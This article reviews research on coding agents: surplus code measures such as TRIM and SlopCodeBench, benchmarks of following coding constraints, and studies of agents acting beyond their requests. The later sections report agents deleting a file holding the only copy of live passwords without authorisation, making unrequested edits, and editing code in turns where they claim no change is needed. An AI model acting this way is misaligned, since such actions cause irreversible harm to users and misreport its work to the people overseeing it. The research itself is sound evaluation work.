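Newer models don't appear to have solved the problem. Snorkel AI, which supports the research, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench*. A recent version lists GPT-6 Astra, at a very high effort setting, as solving 16.3% of checkpoints with an erosion of 0.56, and Claude Opus 5.5 as solving 14.3% with an erosion of 0.70. The leaderboard's verbosity figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. Astra's row lists a verbosity of 0.16 but also has 83% of lines matching a wasteful pattern, which is impossible if verbosity counts every such line.

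### Why verbosity is not overengineering

Some of the code that raises verbosity is overengineered. In one solution to the search-tool problem, the agent's code skips a file if no search rules apply to it, and also if the search finds no matches. Both checks are unnecessary because a loop over an empty list does nothing.

However, many of the rules concern only style. Snorkel AI gives the example of a rule that flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`. Another rule flags code that finds the smaller of two values by hand instead of calling `min`. Duplicated code is even less like overengineering. Programmers who complain of overengineering usually mean that the code has too many abstractions, but the agent's mistake in forge was a missing abstraction.

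Erosion has the same limitation, because a program with a class for every imaginable future need can score 0 if each function is simple. Orlanski, the lead researcher, writes that the project uses "slop" informally to describe surface verbosity and structural patterns, not to judge overall quality.

In an early comparison on the benchmark, Orlanski examined two problems closely and concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 writes duplicated, sprawling code, whereas GPT-5.3 Codex builds too many layers of abstraction. Only the excess abstraction is overengineering. In the later results, the two models have almost the same verbosity, 0.44 and 0.46, and GPT-5.3 Codex has the lower erosion. Two problems are too few to establish a general habit for either model, but they are enough to show that these scores don't distinguish the two faults.

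### Deleting edits until the tests fail

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) defines surplus code as code that can be deleted from an agent's patch without stopping the patch from doing its task. The minimal behaviour-preserving patch is the shortest one that can be made by deleting parts of the agent's patch and that still does the task. The surplus, called CodeSlop, is the number of changed lines in the agent's patch minus the number in the minimal patch.

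This definition doesn't require a human solution for comparison, and it counts even clean, well-written code as superfluous if it isn't needed. The minimum is relative to the solution the agent chose, so the definition doesn't account for shorter approaches.

A patch with n removable parts has 2ⁿ possible subsets, too many to test when n is large. TRIM, the program that searches for a short version, narrows the search by using the record of the agent's work. An agent typically edits some code, runs the tests, edits again and runs them again. TRIM groups the edits that lie between two test runs and treats each group as one attempt. It then proceeds in three passes:

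1. It removes one whole attempt at a time, starting with the latest. If the tests still pass and the patch is shorter, the attempt stays out. Otherwise TRIM restores it.
2. It regroups the remaining edits by file and tries removing each file's edits.
3. It tries removing each remaining edit on its own.

Each pass repeats until no single remaining edit can be removed, although two edits might still be removable together. For example, if one edit renames a variable and another updates the code that uses it, undoing only one breaks the program, but undoing both does not.

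In one case, an agent fixed a memory leak in Linux by changing 21 lines in a single file. It made five edits over three attempts, and only the third attempt passed the test. TRIM removed the first two attempts and two of the three edits in the third, which left three lines identical to the developers' own fix.

The main experiment used Linux kernel bugs. Four agents produced 433 successful repairs, but TRIM could not split 140 of them because each consisted of a single edit. The table gives the share of changed lines that TRIM removed from the other 293. For comparison, the researchers gave an agent running Gemini 3 Flash the same tests and asked it to shorten the patches.

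| Agent that wrote the patch | Removing whole attempts only | Full search | Best result from asking an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% | 13.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% | 11.3% |

For CrashFixer, the full search removed 5.6 lines from an average patch of about 17. When an agent tried to do the same job, between 3.8% and 44.9% of its patches were invalid, depending on the set-up, for example because they brought the bug back or were longer than before. An older technique, which deletes pieces of the finished patch without using the record of attempts, removed 31.5% from CrashFixer's patches. It needed about twice as many test runs, a serious drawback when each run on the kernel takes about half an hour. The full search and the older technique removed nearly the same amount, so the result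 doesn't depend much on the search method.

Mathai and colleagues attribute the surplus to the way agents search for a fix, leaving edits from abandoned attempts in the patch because they have no reason to remove them. Their figures support this only in part. Removing whole attempts accounts for about two thirds of the reduction for mini-SWE-agent, half for CrashFixer and OpenHands, and less than a third for SWE-agent. The rest comes from smaller deletions, including some within the attempt that worked. Some of the deleted edits may also be leftovers, but others could be additions that the agent meant to keep, which is closer to overengineering.

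The researchers also tried TRIM on repairs that SWE-agent had made with Claude Sonnet 4 for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from Python projects. TRIM removed 20.0% of the changed lines in files that already existed, or 63.5% when new files are included. Nearly half of the removed lines were in scripts that the agent had written to reproduce the bug and then left behind, and another 36% were in build and configuration files.

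The average also doesn't show how much the surplus varies between patches. TRIM shortened 90 of the 327 patches in this analysis and left the other 237 unchanged. Eighteen of the shortened patches became identical to the developers' fix.

A patch that TRIM leaves unchanged isn't necessarily minimal, since TRIM can't remove part of a single edit. If an agent replaces a whole function in one step, as GPT-5.4 did with its 60-line repair, TRIM can only keep or remove the fix and the needless validation together, so it would leave the patch unchanged.

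### Passing tests is not the same as being correct

By definition, a minimal patch must still do the task, but TRIM can only check whether it passes certain tests. For the Linux bugs, the test is a single script that caused the crash before the patch. For SWE-bench Verified, the tests are those that the agent wrote and ran while it worked. TRIM can therefore remove any code that isn't necessary to pass these tests, even if a user needs it.

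TRIM can delete necessary code if the tests don't cover it, as Kent Beck's example of a leap-year function illustrates. Years divisible by four are usually leap years, but 1900 was not. Suppose an agent first writes the simple rule and then adds the exception for century years in a separate edit. If the tests cover only 2023 and 2024, TRIM will delete the exception, and the deleted lines will count as surplus.

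TRIM is even more likely to remove code comments and documentation, because ordinary tests don't depend on them. In the SWE-bench patches, it removed all the changes to documentation files and 18.6% of the changed lines in test files. Some of those tests may have been redundant, but a project might want to keep a test that catches a bug if it returns.

Mathai and colleagues measured how much damage TRIM did to patches, using checks that TRIM itself never used. On SWE-bench Verified, three of 330 repairs stopped passing the hidden tests after trimming. For the Linux bugs, they had a language model judge nine times whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix, and took the majority verdict. The share of bugs with a patch that both stopped the crash and was judged equivalent changed by at most about one percentage point.

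These results show that TRIM rarely breaks the main repair, but they do not show that the deleted code was useless. The hidden tests check whether the reported issue is gone, so they would usually still pass if TRIM deleted a guard against a different failure.

Even before any code is deleted, patches that pass the tests often behave differently from the developers' patches. Wang and colleagues had two language models compare agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. Both models found a difference in behaviour in 57% of the agents' patches. A difference may be harmless where the issue leaves room for choice, but tests can't establish which differences matter. More than 10% of the agents' patches changed behaviour in ways unrelated to the issue.

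### Comparing an agent's patch with the developer's

Wang and colleagues also compared the length in characters of each successful agent patch with that of the developers' patch, after removing test files, new files and everything not written in Python. For every model, more than 15% of successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developers' patch. Length was largely unrelated to how many issues a model solved.

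GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled every patch that was longer than the developers' own with the reasons for its extra length. They labelled only about 10% of these patches "overengineered", which covers unneeded classes, functions and modules, configuration options that nobody asked for, general solutions to specific problems, and layers of indirection. This makes the label the most direct measure of speculative abstraction in any of these studies.

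The figure would be even lower as a share of all successful patches, because the labelling models received only patches longer than the human one. But removing new files also hides any needless module that the agent put in a separate file. Issues in established projects also give an agent few architectural decisions to make. An agent makes many more when it builds a new program, and the labelling study includes no new programs.

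The reliability of the labels is largely unknown. Wang and colleagues report no check by human programmers and don't say how often the two models gave the same patch the same label. The shares for scope creep range from 50% to 65%, so the models clearly applied that label differently. The better-documented comparison of behaviour gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 66% of patches in that comparison, GPT-5 mini flagged 62%, and both flagged 57%. These shares imply agreement on about 86% of patches, or a score of roughly 0.7 after discounting chance agreement. The models agreed less about the kind of difference, which is the sort of judgement the labels for length require.

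The instructions also bias the models towards finding fault, because they treat the human patch as optimal and require at least one label for every longer patch. Length is measured in characters, so a patch can be labelled just for using longer variable names. The human patch may also lack a check that the developers should have included, and an agent that adds it would receive the label "overly defensive". The method can also miss needless code. If the developers tidied other code while fixing the issue, an agent's patch can contain needless code without being longer than theirs.

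### How little the methods overlap

The three methods would treat the same piece of code quite differently, as the following cases show.

| Code in the patch | Scan for wasteful patterns | Deletion with TRIM | Comparison with the human patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block copied instead of shared | Counts it | Keeps it if the program uses both copies | Counts it as verbose implementation |
| A needless class, written in the same edit as the fix | Usually misses it | Misses it | Counts it as overengineered |
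| A leftover edit from a failed attempt | Counts only lines that match a pattern or duplicate others | Counts it | Usually counts it as scope creep |
| A stray script in a new file | Counts only lines that match a pattern or duplicate others | Counts it | Excludes it |
| A useful guard that no test triggers and the developers left out | Counts it only if it matches a pattern | Wrongly counts it if it is a separate edit | Wrongly counts it as overly defensive |

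The comparison with the human patch can count surplus code only when the agent's patch is the longer of the two.

Mathai and colleagues measured part of this overlap by applying the verbosity score from SlopCodeBench to the 90 Python patches that TRIM had shortened. TRIM removed 66% of the verbose (wordy or repetitive) lines that the agents had added, but most of those were in stray scripts, which it removed completely. In the projects' source files, it removed only 122 of 650 verbose lines, or 19%. The rest remained because the tests failed without them or because they shared an edit with code that the tests needed.

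## How well do models follow explicit instructions about code?

Researchers can test whether code follows explicit instructions, such as a ban on imports, by listing the constraints in the request and checking the code against each one. They don't need a reference fix or a human patch for comparison. In tests from 2025, strong models met more than 90% of the constraints in ordinary Python tasks, but most of these models broke at least one constraint in more than a third of the tasks.

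### From one request to a score

Gunnu, Guttula and Patel (2025), in *CIFE*, compiled 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. One task asks for a web service that manages a small inventory of products. Its constraints include using the Flask library, handling requests for a product that doesn't exist, replying in JSON (a common data format) and returning the right status code for each operation. A judging model marks each constraint as met or broken, and the researchers summarise the marks in two ways:

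```
per-constraint score = average over tasks of (constraints met / constraints stated)
all-or-nothing score = tasks with every constraint met / all tasks
```

If a model meets 90% of constraints, every task has seven, and the constraints are independent, the chance that it meets all seven in a task is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Without independence, the same 90% can produce very different all-or-nothing scores. In 100 such tasks, the model breaks 70 of the 700 constraints. It could break one in each of 70 tasks, which leaves 30 tasks without violations, or all seven in each of ten tasks, which leaves 90.

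Violations are concentrated in fewer tasks than they would be if models met or missed each constraint independently. GPT-4o met 92.4% of the constraints in CIFE. With seven independent constraints per task, it would have met all of them in about 58% of tasks, but it did so in 65.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the expected figure was 28% and the actual figure was 41.9%.

Some of the clustering arises because tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of constraints. Constraints also depend on one another, so one mistake can break several. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduced the MultiCodeIF benchmark, which includes constraints on which data structure a program uses, the structure's size, and the operations the program performs on it. If a request calls for a stack (a list that adds and removes items at one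 end) and its `pop()` operation, a model that chooses another structure will probably break both constraints. When tasks had four constraints on data structures, GPT-4o met 42.4% of the constraints. If it had met each one independently at that rate, it would have met all four in about 3% of tasks, but it did so in 18.8%. Constraints can also conflict. For example, requiring a docstring for every function makes a line limit harder to meet.

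Models can rank differently by the share of constraints they meet and by the share of tasks in which they meet every constraint. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, tested models on 1,200 tasks with an average of 12.9 constraints each. DeepSeek-V3 met 82.1% of the constraints and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.7%, but Claude met every constraint in 44.4% of tasks, the best result in the test, against 41.4% for DeepSeek. A programmer willing to correct a nearly compliant answer might prefer DeepSeek, while one whose project rejects any violation might prefer Claude. *CodeIF* also reports a stricter per-constraint score, which credits a constraint only if the code also meets the constraints it depends on. This lowers DeepSeek's score to 76.4% and Claude's to 69.2%.

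All these scores weight every constraint equally. In one example from Gunnu and colleagues, the model was asked to write a user registration service that stores passwords only in scrambled form. It used the required libraries but stored the passwords as plain text. This counts as one broken constraint, the same as a badly named variable.

### Checks by program and checks by model

A program can check whether code uses a particular library or whether its variable names follow a convention. In MultiCodeIF, programs check 16 of the 27 constraint types, often by parsing the code. GPT-4-Turbo judges the other 11, which include whether the code is readable and whether its running time stays constant as the input grows.

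A program gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it detects only the forms of compliance its programmer anticipated. A model used as a judge can handle more varied code, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In CIFE, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the code met each constraint and whether it was correct, and the researchers did not run the code. Two professional developers judged a sample of the constraints, and the model agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.83 and 0.84, corrected for chance agreement).

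Even a good judge can distort an all-or-nothing score, because its errors compound across constraints, as the model's do. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of met constraints as broken, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all seven constraints will fail about 13% of the time.

*PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with a single right answer, so it doesn't need a model to judge the responses. A model receives a starting value and a chain of short functions, and must work out the result of each step without running any code. For example, a chain might start with 4, find the next perfect square, convert it to a day of the week, and move each letter back one place in the alphabet. The correct answers are 9, "tuesday" and "stdrczx". The researchers run the functions to get the correct results and compare them with the model's. They can generate unlimited new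 chains, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

PACIFIC's checks are strict, but they test whether a model can trace code, not whether it writes code that obeys a request. Each step uses the previous result, so an early mistake usually makes every later result wrong. On the hardest set, with chains of 15 steps, nearly all of the six models scored 0% and the best scored 28%. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first overall, although most of its errors came from breaking the rules for formatting the answer. On a public leaderboard, it ranked only fourth of the six for both instruction following and coding, so PACIFIC is a poor guide to how well a model follows other instructions about code.

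### Obedient code and working code

CIFE's third score is the share of tasks where the code meets every constraint and the judge also considers it completely correct. The table gives the results for seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Constraints met | All constraints met | All met and code correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
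| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 90.8% | 60.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 41.9% | 16.6% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, produced answers that met every constraint about equally often. Of those answers, the judge considered 73% of GPT-4o's correct, but only 49% of Qwen's. A model can therefore follow instructions well without being equally good at writing code that works. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judge read the code instead of running it, which is a weaker test of correctness.

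Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did run the models' code in *IFEvalCode*, a benchmark of 810 questions covering eight programming languages. Each question is written in both English and Chinese, and comes with one program that tests whether the code works and another that tests whether it follows the instructions. The table gives the pass rates of two models on the English questions.

| Language | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: works | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: follows instructions | GPT-4.1: works | GPT-4.1: follows instructions |
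|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 47.6% | 31.4% | 50.5% | 31.4% |
| JavaScript | 54.0% | 34.0% | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| TypeScript | 29.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| PHP | 59.0% | 27.0% | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Java | 37.3% | 7.8% | 36.3% | 12.7% |
| C++ | 29.0% | 6.0% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| C# | 16.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Shell | 36.0% | 43.0% | 40.0% | 52.0% |
| Average | 38.5% | 22.6% | 36.8% | 23.0% |

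The scores are low by design, because the researchers removed questions that half of a group of models could already answer. The averages support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that models are much worse at following instructions than at writing correct code, but the results by language weaken it. For Shell, the language of command-line scripts, both models followed the instructions more often than they produced working code. For C++, none of the more than 40 models followed the instructions in more than 12% of answers, and for C# none exceeded 6.8%. Models that follow a third of the instructions in Python are unlikely to ignore nearly all of them in C#. Some of the gap may arise because the checking programs reject code that follows the instructions, or because the constraints are harder in some languages.

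The published results also appear to contain errors. In the English table, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini have identical scores in every column. Two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, also match each other in every column. Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore mean little.

When a model wrote working code for the English version of a question, it usually did so for the Chinese version too. It followed the instructions much less consistently across the two versions, even though both state the same constraints. Whether a model obeys a rule may therefore depend partly on how the user words it.

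### Which instructions do models break most often?

In MultiCodeIF, 1,526 of the 2,021 tasks have only one constraint, so different kinds of instruction can be compared without the compounding effect of multiple constraints. The researchers tested six models on these tasks in 14 programming languages. The table gives the reported average for each kind of constraint and the range across models.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Average | Lowest and highest model |
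|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6% | 66.9–78.9% |
| Existing code | Use the method in the given code | 71.3% | 60.0–81.7% |
| Example to imitate | Follow the example code | 58.8% | 33.8–75.4% |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | 54.7% | 42.4–69.7% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3% | 28.3–76.7% |
| Coding style | Use tabs for indentation | 51.8% | 43.8–60.6% |
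| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | 49.3% | 41.8–55.2% |
| Interface | Return a list | 46.8% | 39.9–51.7% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0% | 2.0–67.0% |

The averages differ by up to 2.5 points from those calculated from the six models' published scores, too little to affect the main pattern. Models were best at using a named language, library or feature. The researchers note that such constraints are easy to verify by parsing the code. A model can also meet many of them with a single line, while a required data structure affects the whole program.

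The low average for code quality reflects the choice of models more than the difficulty of the constraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 67% of these constraints, while two small open models met 5% and 2%. Data structure constraints were hard for every model, and the best met only 55.2% of them.

GPT-4o met only half the interface constraints, which is surprising because an instruction like "return a list" is about as simple as an instruction can be. Some of the recorded violations may be mistakes by the programs that check most of these constraints. In a language such as Python, code doesn't have to declare what type of value a function returns, so a parser can't always determine it.

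CIFE classifies constraints by purpose. The models it tested struggled most with constraints on security and privacy and on performance, and less with those on input, output and error handling. Adherence also fell as the number of constraints in a task rose, though it fell more slowly for o3-mini than for the other models.

Yan and colleagues noticed that models tend to ignore prohibitions. For example, when told to avoid `if` statements and use another construction, models still wrote `if` statements. They also broke naming rules and limits on line length. Yan and colleagues observed this by reading the answers and didn't report how often models broke prohibitions compared with other constraints, so their observations don't show how large the difference is.

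### Does it help to give the instruction afterwards?

A programmer can state a constraint in the original request or ask for a change after seeing the code. Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *CODEALIGNBENCH*. They first showed 30 developers pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. The developers chose the solution they preferred and wrote an instruction that would make the other more like it. The researchers sorted these instructions into a catalogue of 228, including "avoid using recursion" and "use more descriptive names".

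They then tested ten models on programming-contest problems in Python, Java and JavaScript. In one setting, the model received the problem and the instruction together. In the other, it received the problem, a first solution and a follow-up instruction to change it.

Models did better with follow-up instructions in all three languages. The median improvement was 18 percentage points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. In Python, GPT-5 went from 74% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 74% to 88%, and GPT-4o from 51% to 83%.

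Mehralian and colleagues suggest that the first solution gives the model useful context, or that one instruction is easier to follow when the model doesn't have to solve the problem at the same time. The scoring may also contribute, because the checker can compare the new code with the old after a follow-up but has only one version after an upfront instruction. For example, "use more descriptive names" is easier to judge when the earlier names are available. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

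Another weakness is that the benchmark uses Claude Sonnet 4, one of the ten models under test, to judge compliance with instructions that need a judging model. The researchers compared its verdicts with their own on 30 instructions and disagreed with four. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The instructions come from developers' preferences, but the researchers did not test whether developers prefer code from the models that follow instructions best.

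MultiCodeIF used a more specific kind of follow-up. When a model broke a constraint, the researchers returned its code with the original request, named the broken constraint and asked for a new version. They did this up to four times.

| Repair rounds | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| One | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Two | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Three | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Four | 83.4% | 78.6% |

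The total gain is large, but the first reminder fixed only about 22% of each model's failures. If the models had just overlooked the constraint, naming it should have fixed more. They may have been unable to meet some constraints, or the checks may have rejected code that already met them. The experiment also didn't test retries without telling the model what it did wrong, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

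Reminders of this kind still look more useful than a failed test, which shows that the program doesn't work but not which rule the model broke. When Chai and colleagues let models retry bug fixes, in some cases with the test results, the models fixed more bugs but usually made no fewer unnecessary edits.

### Old scores and long instruction files

All these scores describe models from 2024 and 2025, the newest of which is GPT-5, so they are not a guide to the models that developers use now. Scores can change quickly from one model to the next. In CODEALIGNBENCH, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 47% of upfront instructions in Python, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, followed 74%.

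The more durable result is that when a request has many constraints, models satisfy all of them much less often than they satisfy any given one. This matters especially for coding agents, which often work under a project file with dozens of standing rules. If an agent follows each of 50 independent rules 99% of the time, it follows all 50 in about 61% of tasks. At 90% per rule, it does so in about 0.5%. Real agents should do better, because many rules apply only to certain tasks and violations tend to occur together in the same tasks.

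None of the six benchmarks tests an agent with such a file. Their tasks are mostly self-contained, with the constraints in the request. An agent may read a rule at the start of a long session and need it hours later, after opening many files whose code breaks the rule. A high score on a single request doesn't show that a model will still follow the rule after a long delay or when the surrounding code breaks it.

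### Would these benchmarks detect overengineering?

A model can overengineer its code and still get full marks on most of these tests. For example, the overengineered version of the price-averaging function meets both of the user's constraints, and a checker that tests only those constraints would not penalize the additions.

MultiCodeIF has 27 types of constraint, including limits on the number of elements in a list and the memory an algorithm uses, but none directly limits how much code a model may add. A judge might mark down needlessly complicated code for poor readability, but only when the request mentions readability. IFEvalCode's instructions can limit the number of lines, which would catch some surplus code. PACIFIC's tasks don't involve writing a program.

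Some benchmarks may favour models that add a lot. Many of CIFE's constraints ask for more code, such as unit tests for at least five edge cases or a comment on every function. GPT-4o-mini generated many of the constraints, under a rule to "allow additional code when needed for compliance". The original request for the inventory service did not mention validating input to prevent attacks, but the final version requires it. A model that always adds such checks could meet this constraint even if the prompt did not include it. This may partly explain why models did relatively well on error handling in CIFE. Zhu and colleagues found that broad checks and fallbacks were the most common kind of surplus code in the bulkiest bug fixes.

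The user requested the extra code in these answers, so it is not overengineering. But the score can't show whether a model added a check because the user wanted one or because it adds checks to everything. To find out, researchers would have to give models the same task with and without the constraint and see whether they leave out the check when the user doesn't request it.

CODEALIGNBENCH comes closest to measuring restraint. Its catalogue includes instructions to remove unused functions, delete unnecessary comments, merge small helper functions into the main code and shorten chains of `if` statements. Developers wrote these instructions while comparing correct solutions, so they are direct evidence that developers want to correct surplus code. But the catalogue also includes instructions to add comments, type annotations and test code, so developers don't always want less code. The published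 scores combine additions and removals, and the checker tests only for the requested change, so a model that deletes an unused function as instructed but also adds a new class would still pass.

A benchmark of this kind could detect many unwanted additions if it included explicit limits on scope, such as "change nothing else". *ANCHOR* includes such limits, but they are rare in the six benchmarks here. They are also prohibitions, a kind of instruction that Yan and colleagues saw models disregard. A model that scores well on requests to use a library or follow a naming rule may therefore not follow limits on scope as well.

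## What do agents do when a request does not say where to stop?

A developer who writes "clean this up" or "delete the old branch" leaves a coding agent to work out how much to change. Researchers have tested what agents do in such cases by repeating a request after the work is done, comparing a project before and after a small task, and planting files that a careful agent would leave alone.

### Refactoring without end

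A request to refactor has no natural end, because almost any code could be arranged differently. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) used such requests to test whether agents keep editing just because the user keeps asking. A language model playing the developer asked each agent to refactor a finished Java program ten times in a row, within one session. The model was instructed never to say what to change, where or why.

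Fifty of the programs were textbook algorithms, each in a single file of 13 to 229 lines, and ten were student assignments of 1,395 to 2,065 lines that had received high grades. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three GPT models, and Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 (15%) of the 3,000 turns.

The first round of edits was often worthwhile. Standard measures of complexity, suspicious patterns and maintenance effort improved sharply after the first turn and barely changed after that, while the classes became steadily more dependent on one another. By these measures, a good agent would tidy the code once and change nothing on the second turn, but no model did this on average.

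The table gives the results for the algorithms. Churn is the number of lines the agent added, deleted or edited, divided by the length of the original program.

| Model | Average turn of first stop | Churn up to first stop | Churn after first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 | not stated |
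| GPT-5.4 | 10 (never stopped earlier) | 31.0 | 0 |

For a 50-line program, a churn of 31 means about 1,550 changed lines. Churn rises faster as the program grows because the number of changed lines is still divided by the original length. On the student assignments, which are much longer, churn up to the first stop was only 0.47 to 0.88.

Over all ten turns, Claude Opus 4.8 changed about 16 times the length of the original program, compared with about 10 times for GPT-5.5, which hardly ever stopped. Opus looks the most restrained when judged only by the first stop, but it made larger edits per turn and often resumed after stopping. One agent replied, "I won't make changes just because the request is repeated", but after a refusal like this, agents often made changes at the next request.

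Jiang and colleagues also report that agents edit the code in the same turn that they claim no change is needed. On the student assignments, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 71.7% of the turns where it made such a claim. This figure is uncertain because the claims were identified by a keyword search. They tuned the search to find turns without edits, but across the 3,000 turns it also matched about 167 turns with edits. They count these matches as errors when they assess the search, but as contradictions when they assess the agents. Some are probably real contradictions, but in others the agent may have called one part of the code clean while editing another.

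The repeated requests mostly made the programs bigger. On the student assignments, GPT-5.5 moved code into a new function or class an average of 22.6 times per program, and merged a small function back into the code that used it an average of 0.1 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most balanced, with averages of 3.5 and 1.5. GPT-5.4 added and later deleted an average of 13 elements per algorithm. The preference for new functions fits Orlanski's early impression that GPT-5.3 Codex builds too many layers. It may also help explain why the GPT models' code had lower erosion scores in SlopCodeBench, since splitting large functions lowers the score.

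This excess differs from a needless rewrite in a bug fix because the user asked for every round of it. An agent that refuses a second request may frustrate a user who can see a problem but can't describe it. Asking for a specific goal is probably the best response, and the agents did so in 275 of the 454 turns in which they made no edits.

Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as a worst case, and few real developers would ask ten times without giving a reason. They also tried an expert user who gave concrete directions, and the amount of churn before the first stop increased. That increase is weak evidence of excess, because an agent that follows a concrete direction is doing what the user wants. The study did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

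### Changes outside the requested function

A more ordinary request is for one small thing in a large project. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,400 such tasks from 115 real projects. In one group of tasks, the agent receives a function's name and description and fills in the missing code. In another, it deletes a file or moves a function to a different file. In the third, it runs or tests a function. Afterwards, software compares the project with its original state, and a language model checks the record of the run for anything the comparison can't show.

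The benchmark has 11 categories of misbehaviour. Seven concern scope: the agent changes the surrounding code, a function's signature, its body or description, or the software environment without being asked, or it needlessly creates, modifies or deletes files. The other four are invalid syntax, poor choice of files to read, heavy use of computing resources, and failure to do the task. The table shows how often three of the agents overstepped when asked to fill in a function. smolagents and OpenHands are open-source harnesses.

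| Unrequested change | smolagents with GPT-5 | OpenHands with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the function's description | 50.5% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Altered surrounding code or imports | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Created another file | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Modified another existing file | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Changed the environment | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.8% |

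The largest figures are for changes to the docstring alone. Do and colleagues accurately describe these as changes to the user's input, but rewording a description is much less serious than damaging neighbouring code. The stronger models rarely did such damage. The highest rate of damage to surrounding code, 21.5%, came from smolagents with Qwen-Coder-30B, a small open model.

The agents overstepped more often in the other two groups of tasks. Claude Code altered a function's body in 30% of the file tasks, which ask only for a deletion or a move. When asked to run or test a function, it left new files in 79% of cases. The 79% figure is harder to interpret because the benchmark allows an agent to write a separate test program when it needs one. A user who asks for a test may also want to keep the file.

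Do and colleagues then tried to reduce the misbehaviour. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses and averaged the rates over all 11 categories.

| Set-up | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules added to the prompt | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Five special tools added | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

Two of the tools trace which parts of the project depend on one another. The other three copy, replace in place or safely remove a piece of code. In the last set-up, CODE-KIT, a second language model reads the request and gives the agent only the rules and tools that suit it. An agent that edits through a tool confined to one function can't accidentally alter the next function. With smolagents, unrequested changes to function bodies and descriptions fell from 11.9% to 0.3%.

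The improvement was smaller in OpenHands, where the agent could still use the general file editor and command line instead of the special tools. The researchers also designed the rules and tools around failures they had seen on the same kinds of task. The gain could be smaller on open-ended work, where it's harder to predict which tool the agent will need.

### Actions that nobody authorised

An agent can also overstep without changing any code. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains a README, some notes, two junk files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files, and two of the three other agents also deleted the passwords.

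The OverEager-Gen benchmark counts an action as overeager if the request doesn't authorise it and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. It tests agents for such actions in about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. Each scenario contains traps, such as deleting `.env.old`, and a fixed program checks the record of each run for them. The benchmark includes a scenario only if a scripted careful agent can finish the task without triggering any trap and a scripted overeager agent triggers at least one.

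Every benchmark of this kind has to define what the user has authorised, and the obvious place to do that is the prompt. Qu and colleagues tested how stating it there affects the result. They ran a separate set of 76 scenarios twice in Claude Code, once with a paragraph stating what the user had authorised and once without it. They kept the files, the traps and the rest of the prompt identical.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the paragraph | Overeager without it |
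|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Claude Code with GLM-4.6 would never overstep on a benchmark that included the paragraph stating the limit. That benchmark would measure instruction adherence, or whether the agent obeys a written limit, but not whether it can infer one the user left out. Developers usually leave the limit out, so any benchmark that states it could make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

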